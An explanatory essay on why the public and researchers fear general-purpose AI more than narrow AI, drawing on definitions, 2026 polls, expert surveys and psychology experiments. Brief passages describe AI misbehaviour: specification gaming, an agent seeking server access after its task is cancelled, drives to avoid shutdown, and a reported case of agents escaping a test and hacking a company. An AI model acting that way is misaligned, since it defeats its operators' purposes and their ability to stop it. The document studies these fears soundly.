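# Why general-purpose AI frightens people more than narrow, human-directed AI, and whether it should

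## What separates general-purpose AI from narrow, human-directed AI

People usually sort artificial intelligence (AI) into two kinds, narrow and general-purpose. Narrow AI, however capable, does only one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Most people picture it as a tool that does the job someone chose for it. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not plan for. The most familiar examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In popular discussion, people often confuse general-purpose AI with something more alarming, a machine that decides for itself what to do.

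The contrast between general-purpose AI and narrow, human-directed AI combines four separate properties: how many tasks a system can handle, how well it does them, whether it acts without a person's approval along the way, and whether people chose the goals it works toward. These properties need not increase together, and in existing systems they don't always. People often imagine that they do, so that a broader system is also more capable, more independent and more likely to have goals of its own.

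### Breadth, competence and autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls the first three properties generality (the range of tasks a system can do), intelligence (how competently it does cognitive tasks) and autonomy (how independently it acts). He distinguishes them to argue that AI high in all three is uniquely dangerous, but the distinctions are just as useful to someone who rejects that argument.

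In practice, according to Aguirre, a narrow system must be retrained before it can take on a new task, while a general-purpose system can do things nobody trained it to do and can learn new tasks while in use. Some people object that language models are narrow too, because their basic training is a single task, predicting text. Aguirre replies that predicting text well requires so many different abilities that training on this one task produces a broad system.

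The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is still unclear. Aguirre classifies AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Disagreements like this are a reason to treat breadth as a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it from 0 to 5, where 0 is no ability at any task, 1 is a single speciality, such as one game, and 5 is every cognitive task that humans perform.

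"Human level" is a poor measure of competence, as Aguirre points out, because people differ enormously at any given task and because a machine can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. The *International AI Safety Report* calls current abilities "jagged" because leading systems write code and answer expert questions in science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" ranks systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one above everybody. The ranking covers both narrow and general systems, so AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go, counts as a narrow virtuoso.

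Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them at almost all. Neither definition mentions independence, so a machine that outdid every human expert but only answered questions would qualify as AGI. Aguirre would not count it, because he reads the letters as "autonomous general intelligence". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the DeepMind scheme treats autonomy as a separate dimension and does not require it for reaching a given level. People who argue about the dangers of "AGI" may therefore have different machines in mind.

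Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human instruction or approval at each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At 0 the system can act only as a person dictates, at 3 it does most of its work alone but needs human input for critical decisions, and at 5 it does everything without oversight. They write that each step up the scale has a drawback, because people direct a more independent system less often or less closely.

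A system's autonomy is partly its developers' choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision separate from agency, which the paper defines roughly as the capacity to act on an environment, for instance through software tools. A program that can spend money and delete files but asks permission each time has plenty of agency but little autonomy. The reverse is true of a program that runs calculations unattended all night.

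An agent, in the sense now usual in AI, is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, adapts over many uncertain steps and works with little or no human oversight. Tool AI, by contrast, answers, predicts or designs when asked and leaves the acting to people. (Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more loosely and lets in some agents, provided people can reliably control them.)

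### Four systems that break the pattern

A modern chess engine beats every human player and can do nothing else. Aguirre points out that people can't predict its next move, or they could beat it, but they can predict the kind of thing it will do, which is play chess.

A trading algorithm is also narrow, but it acts in the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars by itself. The two might use the same forecasting model and differ only in whether a person decides to make each trade. A program can also be independent without being clever, since a bad trading algorithm places orders as freely as a good one.

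By contrast, a chatbot that only answers has a very wide range. It can translate a poem, explain a tax form and draft a eulogy. But it waits for a request, and its answers have further effects only when a person reads them and acts.

The *International AI Safety Report* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code among its examples of the AI agents of 2026. If a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program, it will read the files, change them, run tests and try again when the tests fail. These agents use the same sort of model that powers a chatbot, and developers have mostly added tools, memory and permission to keep going.

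| System | Breadth | Competence | Autonomy | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Superhuman | Picks every move, inside a game that someone else starts | Its programmers |
| Trading algorithm | One kind of decision | Good or bad, depending on the design | High: places orders without approval | The firm that runs it |
| Chatbot that only answers | Wide | Uneven | Low: people start each exchange and do any acting | Developers through training, users through requests |
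| AI agent of 2026 | Wide | Uneven | High, if its settings allow: many actions between human checks | As for the chatbot, though the agent picks many of the steps |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own gradings also show that a more general system can be less autonomous. They give ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, a 3 for generality and a 2 for autonomy. AlphaGo gets only a 1 for generality but a 3 for autonomy, because it needs no help between moves. A Waymo self-driving car scores 2 for generality and 4 for autonomy, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model equipped with tools, scores 3 for both. The car was the narrower but more autonomous of the two, and it also weighed a couple of tonnes and moved through traffic. These grades are two scholars' judgements, not measurements, and agents have become a good deal more capable since.

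### What "goal" means for a machine

In every row of the table, people supply the goal, at least to begin with. How much this tells us depends on what "goal" means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an AI agent to have humanlike mental states. A robot can find its way across a room without having beliefs about it. In this thin sense, a machine's goal is whatever its behaviour steers toward. The word "goal" covers at least three things.

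A goal can be an objective that engineers write down. AlphaGo's is to maximise its probability of winning, which is also exactly what its makers trained it to do. Goals of this sort are the easiest to inspect, but that does not make them safe. A system may engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated objective while defeating its purpose. For example, a program told to make a website load faster might delete all the photographs.

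It can also mean a tendency that a system picks up in training. The OECD's *What is AI?*, which explains the definition of AI shared by the intergovernmental organisation's member countries, gives large language models as an example. Developers train these models to imitate human writing, and the models also pick up whatever objectives are implicit in that writing. The developers may not know what those objectives are.

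Finally, a goal can be an instruction from a user, such as "summarise this contract". Aguirre describes ChatGPT as having all three layers: training to predict text, training to be a helpful assistant, and a goal the user supplies for each job. The user sees only the last layer.

The OECD's earlier definition of AI included the phrase "human-defined" objectives. In 2023 the member countries removed the phrase, and OECD staff explained that a system's objectives can be implicit, for instance when it can learn new ones. The organisation still holds that one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who began its development. Both statements can be true, but the second is less reassuring than it seems. A system's tendencies would not exist if engineers had not started the training run, but it does not follow that the engineers chose those tendencies or could list them. Aguirre goes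 further and calls the idea that AI cannot have its own goals "absolute nonsense". In his view, users of popular chatbots seldom see such goals because developers train them out, and developers could as easily train them in.

### Two senses of "setting its own goals"

A system pursues a final goal as an end in itself, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. People who worry that AI will "set its own goals" may mean either of these two very different kinds of goal.

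Suppose a company tells an agent to make its website faster, and the agent works out that it should compress the images and then that it needs administrator access to the server. In one sense the agent has set these two goals itself, since nobody asked for either. But both are instrumental goals that serve the company's end, so if the company cancels the project, the agent has no further reason to pursue them. An agent that kept trying to get access after the cancellation, with no other task that required it, would seem to be pursuing access for its own sake, as a final goal that no person gave it. The two agents might have behaved identically until the project was cancelled.

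Breaking a task into parts is ordinary for an agent, and it is what makes agents useful. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place this ability in the middle of their scale of goal complexity, at levels 3 and 4. Only level 5 covers systems that generate their own goals without limit, and none of the four systems they grade reaches it. Level 5 also includes the ability to interpret underspecified objectives, which makes it harder to separate choosing means from choosing ends. An agent told to "make the company more successful" has to decide what counts as success, so it chooses part of the goal as well as how to reach it.

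Technical usage adds to the confusion, because "autonomous" can have either sense. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) calls a system autonomous if it achieves a given goal without outside input, such as a car that drives its passenger to an address while obeying traffic law. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) likewise reserves the top of its autonomy scale for a system whose user still specifies the task. But *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which limits the word to systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention. The self-driving car is autonomous by the first two definitions but not by the third. Even Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who carefully keep their scales separate, remark in passing that more general agents can establish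 and pursue their own objectives, although their definition of generality doesn't imply this.

### The claims inside the intuition

People usually contrast general-purpose AI with human-directed AI, meaning AI whose goals are set by people who can also correct or stop it. A system can meet only part of this definition. For example, a firm may choose its trading program's goal but be too slow to halt a bad run of orders. In the extreme case, called loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system at all.

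The intuition that general-purpose AI is more frightening than narrow AI combines four claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

1. People fear general-purpose AI more than narrow AI. This is a claim about people, and it could be true even if the fear had no basis.
2. Goals that a system sets for itself are what makes AI dangerous. If that means intermediate steps, it already applies to agents in daily use. If it means final ends, it concerns a rarer and more disputed case.
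3. Generality is what makes AI dangerous. Taken strictly, this implies that a chatbot that only answers is more worrying than a narrow program that moves millions of dollars unattended.
4. Human direction makes AI safe. For this to hold, choosing a system's goal must give people real control over how the system pursues it. The people doing the choosing must also mean well, since direction by someone who intends harm is simply misuse.

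## What surveys show the public and AI researchers fear

Hardly anyone has tested whether people fear general-purpose AI more than narrow AI. Polls in 2026 show that most Americans worry about powerful AI, but more of them worry about people using AI to do harm than about machines acting on their own. Most of the figures come from the United States, and many are from September and October 2026, when AI was constantly in the news.

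### Machines acting alone and people misusing them

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), and 25% were not. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Most of the rest gave no opinion.

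The question compares autonomy with misuse but does not cover how general the AI is. An "autonomous AI agent" could be a general-purpose system that writes software and sends emails, or a drone that only finds targets. The forced choice also shows only which worry is greater, so someone who picked misuse may be almost as frightened of the agents. In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which fits the emphasis on human wrongdoing.

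CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a survey of 2,051 adults that CBS and the polling firm YouGov carried out on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others, so at least some respondents had both fears. Misuse came first in both polls even though they followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company.

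The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Someone who fears a disobedient machine would want "human control", but so would someone who simply dislikes companies handing decisions to software. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which are narrow but very autonomous systems.

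### Present harms and catastrophes

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract the public from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination by biased systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Different groups read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of risk.

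Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary from the two researchers' own university, the University of Zurich, adds that the participants lived in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it, but they remained more concerned about biased decisions and job losses. The experiments are good evidence that one alarming headline does not displace other worries, though reading a headline in a survey only weakly approximates years of news coverage.

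These survey results are much weaker evidence about narrow and general AI, because an existential threat differs from a present harm in severity, timing and how speculative it is, as well as in the kind of machine people imagine. General-purpose systems can also cause present harms, such as when a chatbot writes disinformation.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a more detailed comparison made by the organisation Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Its 403 American participants rated 16 possible concerns, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, and the use of AI for authoritarian control third. In all three, the harm usually comes from people misusing AI. Autonomous weapons ranked sixth, ceding more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence only thirteenth.

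Even the low-ranked concerns averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned", except the lowest, that AI systems themselves might suffer. People worried about one danger also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between concerns, so the public is unlikely to consist of one group afraid of superintelligence and another afraid of scams.

The top three concerns scored clearly higher than superintelligence, but many concerns in the middle of the list scored too close together to rank with confidence. The ranking of autonomous weapons above superintelligence is therefore only suggestive. If that order is right, it would count against the idea that people fear generality most, because a drone that picks its own targets can be as narrow as a chess engine.

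Roughly half the participants also read a longer description of each danger. The one for superintelligence explained why a machine told to make as much money as possible might try to stop anyone from switching it off. Average concern across the list was 0.14 points higher in this group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, a study this small could easily have missed a small effect. Hoes and Gilardi, who had more than 25 times as many participants, found that their headlines did raise fear of catastrophe.

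### How likely people think the danger is

People can be concerned about a disaster without expecting it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the research firm Ipsos, which asked whether various consequences of AI's growth were a "high risk". Of those polled, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs being lost, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Fewer, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction.

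A third is still a large share of the population to see a high risk of extinction, but it is less than half of the 73% who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about human survival. The two polls were weeks apart, so the wording probably explains most of the difference. People need only accept a possibility to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, but they have to judge how probable extinction is to call it a "high risk". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll that also concerned what AI *could* do, and most respondents believed that it could destroy humanity.

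### Support for delay

Polls on slowing AI down make the public look more united. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A year earlier, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults to choose between faster progress with less government oversight and slower progress with more. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 54% chose the slower option and 23% the faster one.

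Far fewer people want a halt. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American companies should do, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to compete with China. These results are compatible because pausing until a safety evaluation is done is a much milder proposal than giving up the technology.

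None of these answers shows opposition to superintelligence in particular. The questions were about AI development in general or about "powerful AI systems", and a person might want a slower pace because of jobs, electricity bills or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the 86% who said companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, didn't have to say which danger the standards were for.

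Survey respondents can also support a policy without being willing to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of several message themes on 1,063 respondents to find which might move people to act. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. Yet the researchers, who favour stronger regulation, note that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. They explain the gap partly by people's reluctance to think about death and partly by the absence of anything like an AI takeover in ordinary life. The test supports the ranking of themes, but it does not show that either explanation is right.

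### How one person can give all these answers

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and is almost certain that it will make fraud worse. She tells a pollster that she is very concerned about human survival, because a 5% chance of everyone dying is appalling. Asked whether extinction or misuse worries her more, she says misuse, which she expects to see every week. She doesn't call extinction a "high risk", since she thinks it probably won't happen. She would like companies to slow down, but she may never write to her representative about it.

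Her answers are consistent because they measure different things, namely her absolute concern, comparative concern, estimate of likelihood, support for a policy and readiness to act. A campaigner can therefore cite 73% to make the public look frightened or 33% to make it look calm, without misquoting anyone.

The large majorities who say they are concerned about AI cannot establish that people fear general-purpose AI more than narrow AI. Comparative polls so far count against the simple claim that people fear independent machines most. But these polls compare machines with human wrongdoers, or extinction with job losses, whereas a fair test would compare general-purpose AI with narrow AI.

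### Whether breadth itself matters to people

No survey seems to have isolated the effect of generality by asking people about two systems that are equally competent, autonomous and able to do damage, but differ in how many tasks they can perform. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to early 2025, some of them theoretical, and noted that AGI was "almost absent" from the empirical ones. The largest group, 99 studies, dealt with AI in general without saying what kind, and most of the others dealt with a particular sector or application, such as healthcare or self-driving cars.

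The closest thing to a comparison of attitudes toward narrow and general AI dates from January 2019. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, part of a larger report, found that after seeing examples of specific applications, such as translation and disease diagnosis, 41% of Americans surveyed supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning, roughly, machines that can do most human work. Twelve percent thought the effect would be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21% thought it would be "on balance bad".

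The share of people who were negative about the broad machine (33%) is not directly comparable with the share who were negative about AI illustrated by narrow uses (22%). The 33% expected a bad outcome, whereas the 22% opposed a policy, and a person can expect a bad outcome without wanting to stop research. The broad machine was also more competent. And respondents read a definition of AI as able to act "without explicit human instructions", which suggested that even translation software had some autonomy.

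People also mean different things by "AI". Most of the GovAI respondents who were asked to pick out uses of AI chose driverless cars and social robots, but not narrow everyday systems such as Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 1% named anything medical. Many respondents in 2026 therefore take a question about "AI" to be about a general-purpose system, so their answers can't serve as a neutral baseline.

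When pollsters do ask about specific uses, people seem to care about what is at stake and whether a human checks the result. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people to imagine an AI tool that had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even with a tool this narrow and accurate, only 3% would rely on it alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both.

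In a CBS News *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes or making medical diagnoses. How serious a mistake would be might explain the difference, but breadth cannot, because the same chatbot could attempt all four tasks. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a similar preference for AI that assists with some high-stakes decisions over AI that makes them alone. This preference concerns autonomy, which experimenters have studied more directly than pollsters.

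### What divides AI researchers

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 specialists on whether future AI will be a tool or have drives of its own. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About two-thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI from causing serious harm. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. The table gives the five statements that Field uses to define two outlooks, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

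| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
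| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others exaggerated the risks. Those who believed AI would have self-preservation drives tended to be more concerned about catastrophe. The survey shows clusters of beliefs rather than two camps of people, although Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints". Field did not sort the respondents into groups and count them, and the correlations are mostly modest. The two viewpoints also overlap considerably. If 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

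Safety researchers differed most from the others over whether catastrophic risks are overstated. They also firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off, while academics and engineers were closer to neutral. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field ran it. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

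Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea well were less likely to believe that future AIs would be tools without goals (29% against 41%). The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have looked up the arguments because they were already worried.

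Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, including one on the danger of misaligned machines by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The respondents' opinions barely changed. This is some evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and one short text can't convey everything in the literature.

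The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which leaves open whether such a system would act independently. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal" (independent of each other) and that current language models had no motives of their own. Another thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not an evil AI, which is close to what most of the public said in 2026. Field had published the survey by early 2025, before the agents of 2026 existed, so some of these researchers may have changed their minds since.

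## Why autonomous machines feel threatening

People find a machine more threatening when they believe it can act without human instructions, even if it does only one narrow job. Psychologists have found this with robots, a shopping app and, less clearly, a banking assistant. None of their experiments varied how many tasks the machine could do, so the results explain fear of autonomy much better than fear of generality.

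### Robots that can refuse an order

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots performing tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as only able to follow commands. They then measured two kinds of perceived threat: realistic threats to people's jobs, resources or safety, and identity threats to the sense that humans are distinctive.

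Viewers of the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general, not only the ones they had watched, as posing greater realistic threats and greater threats to human identity. They were also more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain this hostility statistically, but realistic threats often explained more of it, so the perceived threat to human identity was only part of the reaction.

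The description combined independence with disobedience, which don't always go together. A robot vacuum cleaner works unsupervised but still stops when its owner presses a button. Viewers may have minded the robots' ability to refuse an order more than their ability to work alone, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Stein, Liebold and Ohler (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, studied the same reaction in a laboratory. They had 125 people interact with a virtual-reality character that participants believed embodied a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The system was narrow, but it still unsettled some people. Participants' attitudes about human uniqueness and about how much control they had over the situation both predicted how threatened they felt. The more threatened they felt, the more they disliked the system. These are correlations, so people who already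 disliked such technology may also have felt less in control when they met it.

A machine that looks human can also threaten people's sense that humans are unique. In the psychology paper *I, Robot*, 55 students rated pictures of mechanical robots, humanoid robots with a face but no skin or hair, and androids that could pass for people. The more human a robot looked, the more it blurred the line between humans and machines, and this blurring accounted for how much damage the students thought it could do to people and their identity. In a second study, with 60 participants, those who attributed more thought and self-control to a mechanical robot also rated it as more damaging (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was similar for humanoid robots but too weak to be reliable for androids. Both samples were small and mostly young women, so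 the exact numbers may not hold for other people.

Someone who fears a robot may also fear its owner. Ferrari and colleagues describe earlier research in which 900 Japanese respondents commented on videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations. Many feared that the robots would threaten human relations and identity, and that people would use them for evil.

### A shopping app and a banking assistant

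Most AI has no body, but people can still feel threatened by it. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies, with 1,897 participants in total, on why people believe conspiracy theories about AI, such as the theory that governments use it to control society. The researchers also asked participants how much they worried that AI would cause something bad to happen to society, which is closer to ordinary fear.

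In Study 1, 300 Americans rated AI in general. Those who considered it more autonomous believed more of the conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.32) and worried more about society (0.28). Perceived intelligence was not clearly related to either (0.09 and 0.05), even though participants who thought AI was intelligent also tended to think it was autonomous (0.42). Perceived intelligence did correlate weakly with feeling personally threatened (0.18).

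The other three studies were experiments. In Study 2, 400 people read about ShopWise, a fictional system that recommends products in a shopping app. Some read that it needed instructions from its users, and others read that it did not. The researchers also varied whether ShopWise aimed to maximise its users' interests or those of the app's developers. Study 3 used the same design for ChatBanker, a chat assistant that helps customers use a banking app and may give them financial advice. Study 4 repeated the ShopWise experiment with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China.

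The table shows the average perceived threat to society on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study and product | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, ShopWise | 2.66 | 3.31 | 2.82 | 3.16 |
| Study 3, ChatBanker | 2.98 | 3.19 | 2.80 | 3.35 |
| Study 4, ShopWise | 2.76 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 3.48 |

In every study, people saw more of a threat when the product was more autonomous and when it served the company instead of its users. But every average was below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the typical participant was only mildly worried. In Study 4, high autonomy raised the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and serving the company raised it by a little over half. Conflicting interests may not generally matter more than autonomy, because autonomy made the bigger difference in Study 2.

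Autonomy and conflicting interests raised the perceived threat even though ShopWise only recommended products and ChatBanker only dealt with banking. This is good evidence that people don't need to imagine a general-purpose machine to feel threatened. Breadth might still add to the perceived threat, but no participant read about a broad system, so the experiments didn't test this.

American participants in Study 4 also thought the more autonomous ShopWise was less aligned with its users' interests, although the researchers varied autonomy and interests separately. Chinese participants did not make this inference. At least some people seem to assume that a machine that can act without them will not act in their interests.

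All four studies mainly measured belief in conspiracy theories, but a person can fear AI without believing in any conspiracy. The researchers expected autonomy to make people feel that society was under threat, and this feeling to make conspiracy theories more believable. The results of Studies 2 and 4 fit this explanation. In Study 3, autonomy still increased conspiracy beliefs, but perceived threat did not account for the increase. This may be because the ChatBanker descriptions hardly changed how autonomous the product seemed (ratings of 3.56 and 3.04, compared with 4.92 and 2.99 in Study 4).

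Zhao and colleagues then pooled the data and concluded that perceived threat does link autonomy to conspiracy belief. But in their table of pooled results, autonomy lowers perceived threat, the reverse of what each separate study found. They may have swapped the labels for autonomy and shared interests.

The descriptions of a highly autonomous product also suggested that it might invade users' privacy, so participants may have been reacting to surveillance as much as to autonomy. The results don't show whether participants feared the app or the people behind it, either. Those who believed that humans were plotting with AI tended to believe that AI itself was plotting too (a correlation of 0.78), and the researchers combined the two beliefs into one score.

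For *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) surveyed 891 people in Germany about how threatening they found AI in medicine, job recruitment and lending. They distinguished between systems that recognise patterns, predict outcomes, recommend actions and make decisions. Respondents saw little threat in a medical AI that recognised an illness, predicted its course or recommended a therapy. They were more apprehensive about one that decided on the treatment by itself. The same program could recommend a treatment or decide on it, so respondents were probably bothered that no doctor was involved in the decision.

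Kieslich and colleagues also distinguish threat from fear. In the theories they draw on, people feel afraid when they judge a threat to be serious and see little they can do about it. Their example is a tiger, which frightens people far more in the wild than in a zoo, though it is equally strong in both. Likewise, a very capable AI may cause little fear if people think they can contain it.

### Dread and the unknown

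Psychologists found a similar pattern in fears of older technologies. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of people to rate thirty activities and technologies on characteristics such as whether the risk was voluntary, familiar, controllable or potentially catastrophic. A few underlying factors could summarise most of the ratings, and Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made two of them famous. "Dread risk" is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people who did not choose it. "Unknown risk" is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power was at or near the worst end of every scale. Dread is the better predictor of how risky people think something is.

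Slovic's account predicts that people will dread AI they can't control and can't survive, whether it is narrow or general. A narrow program that reads medical scans under a doctor's supervision should cause little dread, because it can harm only one patient at a time and someone checks its work. A drone that chooses its own targets should cause a great deal, though it is no broader than the scan reader. Among general-purpose systems, a chatbot that only answers questions should cause little dread, since people use it by choice and can close the window. A superintelligence would score close to the maximum on both of Slovic's factors, because it might be impossible to control and could kill people who never agreed to its development, and nobody has ever seen one.

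Breadth could still increase fear by adding unknown risks, because no one can list every way a general-purpose system might go wrong. People might therefore fear a broader system more than a narrower one that is equally easy to stop. This has not been tested, and daily use may weaken the effect by making general-purpose systems familiar.

People also tend to think a technology is safer the more useful they consider it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI* (2024), which compares how the public and academic AI experts see AI, describes this pattern, which researchers have found for many earlier technologies. But usefulness and danger often increase together. An AI agent that is good at repairing software, for example, may also be good at breaking into it. A programmer who relies on such an agent may underestimate its risks,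 while someone who has no use for it may overestimate them.

### What fiction adds

Long before anyone had used a chatbot, fiction had given people pictures of intelligent machines. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process.
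- They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, but fear that people will then no longer need one another.
- They hope that AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them.

In each pair, control connects the hope to the fear. Only the last fear requires the machines to rebel. In the other three, people lose control more subtly, and the machines may do exactly what they are asked. For example, a society whose robots did all the work would have what it wanted, but its members might have lost any say in how it ran.

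In a lecture summary, Dihal explains why stories about obedient machines so easily become stories about rebellion. Imagined machines need humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes, but those qualities also let them refuse. A robot butler that can work out what its owner really wants can presumably also decide that it would rather do something else. Such plots depend on the mistaken assumption that greater competence always brings greater independence.

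Stories may also affect what people imagine when someone mentions AI. *Scary Robots*, a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked people to describe AI in their own words and then to evaluate the eight hopes and fears. According to Kieslich and colleagues' account of the survey, about a quarter of the British public confuses AI with robots. Fiction has influenced ideas about safety too. A US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules that keep robots obedient and harmless in his stories, according to the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. Dihal calls the Laws a storytelling device.

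Journalists use the same imagery. The Berlin research institute HIIG criticises a magazine cover that showed a robot's head, half human and half metal skull, with one glowing red eye. The article was about chatbots exploited for cyberattacks, drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese robots, which have little in common. HIIG writes that "only what looks like an agent can be feared like one." This is a fair criticism of the cover but too strong as a psychological claim, because ShopWise had no face and people still found it more threatening when it acted by itself.

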